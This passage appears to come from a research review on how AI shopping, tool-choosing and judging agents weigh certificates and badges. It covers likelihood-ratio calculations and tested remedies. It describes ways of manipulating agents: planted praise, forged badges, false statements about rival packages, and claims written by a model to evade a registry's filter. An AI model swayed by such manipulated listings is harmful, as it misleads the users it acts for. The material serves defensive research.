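Few certificates allow such a check. With the Delve reports, outsiders had to infer from repeated sentences whether anyone had tested the controls. But the record can't prove that the transcripts came from the stated model or that the examiner didn't leak the secret number to the author, so readers still have to trust the examiner on both points.

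### What the test costs and what it can establish

Existing benchmarks contain too little evidence for such decisions. *SkillsBench*, a collection of 87 tasks with matching skills, offers 18 comparisons per skill, and the full procedure would admit only 2.4 skills on average with that many. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that the median helpful skill needs 56 test variants for a single test at the 5% level, and 135 when errors are controlled across the whole library. These estimates are rough because they had to treat results from different models and agent programs as test variants.

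The researchers also ran the test on real models. The table shows some of the results with Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Text given to the agent | Variants used | Passes with it | Passes without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guide to reading certain log files | 28 | 28 | 0 | Admitted |
| General advice on reading log files | 209 | 12 | 11 | Refused |
| Published skill for formatting references | 72 | 71 | 61 | Admitted |
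| General advice on news writing | 44 | 9 | 1 | Admitted |

These tests cost less than $10 for each study on generated tasks. Rejecting a useless skill usually takes longer than admitting a very helpful one, so a registry that receives many poor submissions will spend most of its testing money on them.

The advice on news writing was meant to be a placebo and contained none of the rules that the test graded, but it may have led the model to apply conventions it had already learned. It was right to admit the advice, because the test establishes only that a text raises the pass rate, not why.

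The certificate applies only to the model and kind of task tested. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote another text with deliberately wrong shortcuts for mathematics problems. It lowered Haiku's pass rate by 31 points but raised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's by 5.7, apparently because it kept that model from running out of space during long calculations. The improvement was too small for the gate to admit the text within 600 variants. Three published mathematics skills lowered both models' pass rates, and the gate refused all of them.

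A certificate of helpfulness is not evidence that a skill is safe. The test grades only whether the agent completed its task, so a skill can pass while doing something its user would never allow. Chettupalli and Dingari ran the SkillSpector scanner on the 232 skills that belong to the SkillsBench tasks and found no significant relationship between a skill's risk score and how much it helped. The scanner advised against installing eight skills, six of which belonged to tasks where skills had improved the agents' results. On closer reading, only one of the eight raised a real concern. The researchers recommend showing the scan result in a separate field so that nobody assumes the certificate covers safety too.

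### Binding a certificate to a version

Scan labels and admission records describe the files tested, but those files can change while the listing stays the same. For many skills, Skills.sh and Skills Directory link to the developer's online project instead of distributing their own copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose links led to seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. ClawHub reduces this risk by distributing its own copies.

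A certificate should therefore include a fingerprint of the files, which an agent can check against the files it is about to load. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for a whole agent. A digital signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the formal description of industry rules that the tests are based on. Changing any of these would invalidate the certificate, and no other agent could use it.

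Version binding catches only changes that somebody can detect. A company that offers a model over the internet may alter it without changing its name, so Chettupalli and Dingari say that their certificate describes the agent as the provider served it during the test. Certificates therefore also need an expiry date, which Tuan and Sanyal require.

These are design requirements that Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study did not test. The study compared ways of generating test scenarios, and the best covered 48.3% of a checklist of regulations on average. Their design requires at least 95%, so none of these methods would have been good enough for a valid certificate.

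Strict version binding can also keep a faulty version in use. Chettupalli and Dingari's rules require a new version of an admitted skill to do better than the old one. An update that repairs a security flaw without improving the agent's results would probably fail that test, leaving the flawed version certified. A registry could avoid this by withdrawing the old certificate when it learns of the flaw, and by admitting the repaired version if it passes a security review and the agent still does better with it than with no skill.

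## How an automated evaluator should weigh a certificate

Ordinary software can do most of the evaluation of a certificate before a language model reads anything. It can check with the issuer that the certificate is valid, compare names and dates, and calculate how much the certificate should change the odds that a subject is good. This leaves fewer judgments to the model, which helps because models often give weight to claims they cannot check.

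### From a badge to a claim

The evaluator should first ask the issuer whether the certificate exists and is still in force. It should get the issuer's address from a list of certifiers kept by the evaluator's operator or from an accreditation database, never from the seller's page, which may link to an invented certifier. If the issuer doesn't confirm the certificate, the evaluator should find out whether it expired or never existed, because a forged certificate is strong evidence of dishonesty, while an expired one may only mean that the company missed an audit.

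Next, the evaluator checks whether the company's legal name, the product, the version and the dates on the certificate match what it is about to use. For software, it can also compare file fingerprints. A certificate for last year's version shouldn't get full weight, but it may still be weak evidence about this year's, because developers seldom rewrite everything.

The evaluator should then write out the certificate's claim in one sentence, such as "In March 2026, this firm found that the company's AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001 at its Dublin office." If the question is whether the company's chatbot gives safe medical advice, that claim is barely relevant. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 however good the audit was, and the evaluator can stop examining the certificate.

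### Estimating the ratio

If the claim is relevant, the evaluator has to estimate how much more often good subjects apply for the certificate than bad ones, and how much more often they pass. Suppose that 90% of subjects are good. Half of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones apply to a strict certifier, which passes 90% of the good applicants and 10% of the bad. In addition, 5% of all bad subjects forge the badge. Among 1,000 subjects that gives:

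| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 900 | 100 |
| Applicants | 450 | 30 |
| Genuine badge | 405 | 3 |
| Forged badge | 0 | 5 |
| No badge | 495 | 92 |

Without the forgeries, the likelihood ratio is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.03 = 15

The badge raises the odds that a subject is good from 9:1 to 135:1, or a probability of 99.3%. Five forgeries among 1,000 subjects raise the share of bad subjects with a badge from 3% to 8%. This cuts the likelihood ratio by almost two-thirds, from 15 to 5.6 (0.45 / 0.08), and lowers the probability to 98.1%. Checking with the issuer exposes all five forgeries and restores the ratio to 15.

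Real evaluators don't know these percentages, but they can often learn something about them. If large customers demand the certificate from every supplier, good and bad suppliers apply at similar rates. If it mainly attracts unknown sellers who want to look established, bad sellers may apply more often than good ones. An applicant that chooses and pays its own certifier can look for a lenient one, which is much harder under a system that assigns auditors at random.

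A certifier's refusal rate limits how good its test can be. Let r be the share of applicants it refuses and b the share of applicants that are bad. Even if it refuses only bad applicants, it catches no more than r / b of them, so

P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad) ≤ 1 / (1 − r / b)

If 10% of applicants are bad and a certifier refuses only 2% of all applicants, it catches at most a fifth of the bad ones, so the ratio for passing is at most 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. A high refusal rate proves much less. The strict certifier in the example refuses 72 of its 480 applicants, or 15%, but a certifier that refused 15% by lottery would have a ratio of 1. A certifier that never revokes a certificate may have excellent clients or may never check them again, so the evaluator should ask how many surprise checks it made.

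An evaluator should count a second certificate only for the evidence it adds to the first. Two independent certificates, each with a likelihood ratio of 15, would have a combined ratio of 225. But suppose 80% of the good subjects and 60% of the bad ones that have the first certificate also have the second, perhaps because both certifiers rely on the same audit. The second certificate then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and the combined ratio is 20.

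Finally, the evaluator compares the odds with the cost of being wrong. If using a good subject brings a gain of G and using a bad one a loss of L, using the subject is worthwhile when

P(good) / P(bad) > L / G

An evaluator that hasn't looked for a badge should accept a loss of up to 9 times the gain. If it has found a badge but hasn't checked it, the limit rises to about 51 times the gain, and if it has confirmed the badge, the limit is 135 times.

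An evaluator can use the same figures to calculate what a check is worth. Five of the 413 badges on display are forged, so each check has a 1.2% chance of preventing a loss. If a bad supplier would cost the evaluator $10,000, it should pay up to about $120 to check a badge. If the loss would be $5, the check is worth 6 cents. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated buying and selling, similarly recommends introducing verification first where dealings are frequent and valuable. Frequency matters because one check can serve many purchases.

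### When the facts are unknown

Often nobody outside the certifier knows who applied or how many failed. The evaluator can then try a range of plausible values and see whether its decision changes. Suppose it trusts the strict test, which good applicants pass nine times as often as bad ones, but knows nothing about who applies. It might assume a factor for applying between 0.45, the upper estimate for TRUSTe, and 1. That gives a likelihood ratio between about 4 and 9, and odds of 36:1 to 81:1 after seeing the badge. The missing information therefore affects the decision only if a bad choice would lose between 36 and 81 times what a good one gains. If it would lose 20 times as much, the evaluator can go ahead, and if it would lose 200 times as much, the certificate isn't enough.

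If the quality of the test is unknown too, the evaluator should give the badge no weight and look for direct evidence. It can run its own test, begin with a small order or pay for information. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which a buyer's agent makes tiny payments to unlock verified data about a product. These payments would give the data supplier a customer other than the seller. However, sellers would choose which data to expose, so they could hide poor test results. An agent would still have to ask why a result was missing.

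### When a missing badge is informative

In the example, 495 of the 587 subjects without a badge are good, so a missing badge lowers the probability that a subject is good from 90% to 84.3%. A missing badge would be a much worse sign if 95% of good subjects applied instead of half. Only about 131 good subjects would then lack a badge, compared with 92 bad ones, and the probability would fall to 59%.

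Only 0.2% of the popular websites in Edelman's study had the TRUSTe seal, so its absence was no evidence either way. A missing badge also means little if the subject is new, too small to justify the fee, or so well known that it doesn't need one. And an agent must check the certifier's records before concluding that a certificate is missing, because some companies don't advertise theirs.

### Remedies for shopping and tool-choosing agents

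In the ACES experiments, telling the agent what the shopper wanted almost eliminated the effect of the random "Overall Pick" tag. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2025 with two changes to the prompt. The table shows how much the tag multiplied a product's odds of selection.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.7 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
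| Ignore the product's position | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The instruction to ignore position had already weakened the tag's effect, perhaps because it also listed price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags" as the criteria for judging. Adding that the user was price sensitive removed the rest of that effect. But the agents then also gave less weight to useful evidence. Claude's weight on ratings fell by more than half and Gemini's by three-quarters. This remedy therefore suits shoppers who want the cheapest product, but it doesn't teach an agent how much weight a badge deserves.

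In Wang's experiments on tool listings, a general warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners had little effect. It reduced the choice of the heavily advertised tool in only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 percentage points. Labelling that tool "Sponsored" worked better, reducing its share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Unlike the warning, the label identified which listing to doubt. These comparisons were exploratory and used task types chosen because sales language had worked well on them before.

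Wang also changed the format of the listings. In these trials, the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120. GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the limits appeared in prose beside the praise, and 88% of the time when they appeared in separate fields with no sales text. Most of the improvement came from removing the praise, since the model chose correctly in 84% of trials with unpraised prose. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields alone made no clear difference, but removing the sales text raised correct choices by 13 percentage points.

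Even with only the fields, nano chose the wrong tool in 30% of the file-management trials, where one limit was in megabytes and the other in gigabytes. Registries could help by stating limits in the units that tasks use. Wang did not test cases where the fields themselves are false.

That gap matters for certificates because a field can make a badge more persuasive. When ACES presented products as a plain data list, the "Overall Pick" tag multiplied the odds of selection by 11 to 24, compared with 2 to 9 on the web page. Part of the difference could come from agents choosing more consistently in the list, but by the earlier price calculation, the tag also offset a larger price rise in the list (168% to 253%) than on the page (65% to 138%). A registry should therefore fill in a "certified" field only after checking with the issuer, and should include the scope, version and expiry date.

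False statements about rivals are harder to correct with a label. Louck and colleagues tried several treatments on the 72 pairs of software packages in which one publisher lied about the other. They also tested whether each treatment changed the agent's choices between real packages with honest descriptions. These results are all for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Treatment | Cases in which the lie succeeded | Honest choices changed |
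|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that the statements are unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Keep the sentence but mark it as not to be used | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

In three cases, the mark failed because the agent mistook it for an official warning about the honest package. Text presented as the registry's own can give a seller's claim more authority, even if it is meant to give it less.

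The researchers then tested 13 other models with and without the sentence. With it, the lie succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%). Removing it left 44 of those 426 decisions (10.3%) unchanged, or about 5% of all decisions. Some of the 44 had nothing to do with the lie. One small model repeatedly misread which of two dates was later and often chose the same package even when it saw no description.

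A language model finds the sentence by identifying who is making the statement and whom it is about. Publishers may describe their own packages. Only someone the registry has designated, such as a security team reporting a flaw, may make statements about another publisher's package. Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a statement is true. The model flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. A second model screened 600 of those pairs, and the two models agreed on just two of the eight that either had flagged.

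If the rule were applied to badges as written, it would allow a seller to say "our product is certified," because the seller is talking about its own product. A registry would need a stricter version that allows only the certifier to state that a certificate exists.

### Remedies for AI judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most direct test of remedies for bias toward claimed authority. Judges were given 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. In each pair, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, and the right answer had no such support. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

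| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warned about claimed authority | Asked to review its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

For the review, the judge checked its verdict for signs of a particular bias and then decided again. This improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of seven biases and three models. For authority bias, however, the warning worked better, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors compared with 28 for the review. During the review, Claude often identified a citation as invented but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. When asked to look for "any systematic bias" rather than a specific one, Claude was only 80.8% accurate.

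This test can't distinguish a judge that weighs citations carefully from one that rejects every answer with a citation. The answer with the citations was always wrong, so the second judge would have scored 100%. Before using such a warning on certificates, a developer should also test the judge on cases where the authority is real and supports the better answer.

Another remedy is to make the judge examine the work before it can justify a preference. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quotations on each summary, locked the notes, and only then asked for scores and a ranking. To test this, they showed the judges false labels and later revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the five small models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. With locked notes, they changed 5% to 22%. Giving the judge a list of criteria without locking the notes hardly helped.

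The fixed notes also made judges declare many more ties, which was usually right because most pairs had the same content. A judge that has declared a tie has less reason to change its verdict when the labels change, so the method might help less when one answer is clearly better.

A second model can also check the first. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models from six families on four kinds of bias, including deference to authority. On a mixed set of questions, the best combination raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.4%, a modest gain for running another model. No single auditor was best for every bias, and the method for choosing an auditor requires knowing which bias is present.

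### Auditing the evaluator

These remedies worked only on some models, so an operator has to test its own evaluator. The operator can start with the label swaps that Marioriyad and colleagues used, but the test cases should resemble the evaluator's real work. Averaged over all judges and labels, swapping the labels moved verdicts by about 23 points on short stories and 18 on factual questions. The labels also appeared less often in the judges' explanations for the stories, so an audit that used only factual questions would have made the judges look fairer and more open about the labels' influence than they were.

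An operator could test the evaluator by showing it the same product with no badge, with a badge from an invented certifier, and with a confirmed certificate. The invented badge should not change the verdict. If it changes none of 300 randomly chosen verdicts, it probably changes fewer than 1% of verdicts overall.

A confirmed certificate should change the evaluator's judgement, and the operator can measure the change by asking for a probability with and without the certificate. If the probability rises from 90% to 97%, the odds rise from 9:1 to about 32:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If the operator's own estimate of that ratio is 15, the evaluator is too sceptical, and if it is 1, the evaluator is too trusting. A label-swap test alone would count any response to the certificate as bias.

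The operator should repeat the audit whenever the model changes. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference shifted from the bottom row of products to the top row. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to price, ratings, position and endorsements. Users could then check whether badges easily sway an agent before choosing it, but sellers could use the same information to target it.

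*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to test recommendations for single decisions when there is no right answer to check them against. The tests, in order, are repeating the question, reordering or rewording the options, making the situation more specific, and extending it to related situations. A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests gets no support, and the others get more support the further they hold. In a study of 100 choices between two options, recommendations with more support tended to be those that people agreed on, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of seven models.

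The rewording tests could also include swapping an uninformative badge. But a consistent recommendation can still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest publisher's package every time, so repeating the question would probably have made its answer look reliable.

### Trust, hide or check

An operator can let its evaluator trust badges, hide badges from the evaluator, or check each certificate and give it a calibrated weight. For the 1,000 subjects in the example, including the five forgers, the best policy depends on how harmful a mistake is. Each good subject that the evaluator uses counts as a gain of 1, and the table shows the total gain for different losses from a bad subject, before subtracting anything for the checks themselves.

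| Policy | Loss of 5 | Loss of 30 | Loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: use every subject with a badge and no others | 365 | 165 | −75 |
| Hide: treat all subjects alike | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Check and calibrate | 425 | 315 | 225 |

When mistakes cost little, hiding badges is better than trusting them, because the evaluator can use the many good subjects that never applied for one. When mistakes are expensive, an evaluator that can't see badges uses nobody because no subject is a safe choice, and one that trusts badges loses money on the forgeries. Checking badges does best in all three columns, as long as the checks cost less than they save and the estimated ratio is roughly right.

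A genuine seal is weak evidence of trustworthiness if the certifier's standards are lax. All 50 untrustworthy sites in Edelman's study had genuine TRUSTe seals, which an evaluator could have confirmed from TRUSTe's member list. If it had then given those seals the weight of a strict certificate, it would have been more confident in wrongly trusting the sites than an evaluator that knew nothing about TRUSTe.

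Hiding badges is better when a certificate can add little, for example when a judge can read two stories and pick the better one. It is also a sensible default until someone has estimated the ratio. Hiding badges discards useful evidence in purchasing and security, where an agent can't test everything itself.

The experiments suggest having software check certificates and remove every unconfirmed badge and certification claim before the model sees the listing. The model then examines the product and records its findings. Afterward, the software adjusts the odds for any confirmed certificate, so the model never has to decide how much weight to give a certifier's name. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement. Removing claims is probably its weakest part, since sellers can say "certified" in many ways.

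### Applicants who know the rule

A published rule gives bad subjects a reason to do whatever it rewards. If evaluators gave the strict certificate a ratio of 15, more bad subjects would apply for it. That would weaken the certificate, but it would become worthless only if bad applicants also got better at passing the test. Suppose all bad subjects applied, instead of 30%, while good subjects applied as before. Leaving forgeries aside, the ratio would fall to 0.45 / 0.10, or 4.5, which is still useful. If the bad applicants also learnt to pass half of the time, it would fall to 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9, and the badge would be weak evidence that a subject is bad.

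It is better to publish the rule than to keep it secret, because sellers can discover a secret rule by changing their listings and watching their sales. The particular test should still be unpredictable, with surprise visits or hidden test variants whose results anyone can recompute afterwards. The operator should also periodically test a random sample of subjects with and without the badge and update its estimate of how informative the badge is.

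Some rules are also harder to exploit than others. Louck and colleagues explained their rule to a language model and told it to write claims that would get past the rule. Nearly all the claims got past, but they changed only 6 of 348 decisions (1.7%). One successful claim was that "we retired the old download counter after it sailed past its fourth comma". In these trials, statements vague enough to get past the rule were usually too vague to persuade the agent. This result is encouraging, but the trials covered only 29 templates and one agent, and real sellers have more time and more to gain.

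Wang suggests removing the incentive to pay for praise. If a registry hides sales text from agents and lists tools in random order, praise no longer brings traffic. Certificates can't work this way, because good applicants need some reward for seeking one. The alternative is to penalize cheating later. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* points out that sellers can't easily escape their past conduct when a verified identity follows them from one market to another, unless new identities are easy to get. Revoking a certificate does little harm to a seller who can return under another name the next day.

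### What certifiers could publish

A certifier could make all of this much easier by publishing a machine-readable record of each certificate. The record would need to include the subject, version, scope, dates, current status and the certifier's signature. A list of past holders would let researchers repeat Edelman's comparison and estimate who applies for certificates.

A certifier could show how good its test is by having somebody else run trials with planted faults every year, and publishing how many faulty and sound subjects passed. Researchers have already run such trials on website scanners. The certifier should also publish the number of applications, refusals, withdrawals, surprise checks and revocations, along with what it charges and whether the fee depends on the verdict. A refusal rate alone isn't enough, because the certifier could easily inflate it by rejecting hopeless applicants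 or encouraging them to apply.

Certifiers have little reason to publish figures that might embarrass them, but a large buyer could tell its agents to give no weight to certificates from any certifier that withholds such figures. Good applicants would then have a reason to choose a certifier that publishes them.

Publishing the names of refused applicants would help evaluators but could also do harm. In the example without forgeries, a subject that never applied has an 86.5% probability of being good, while one that the certifier refused has only a 62.5% probability. Without the names, an evaluator that sees no badge can't tell these cases apart. But 45 of the 72 refused applicants are good, and the risk of public refusal might discourage others like them from applying. For security certificates, the names would also show attackers where to look. A certifier could publish the totals immediately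 and name an applicant only if that applicant advertises a certificate it doesn't have.
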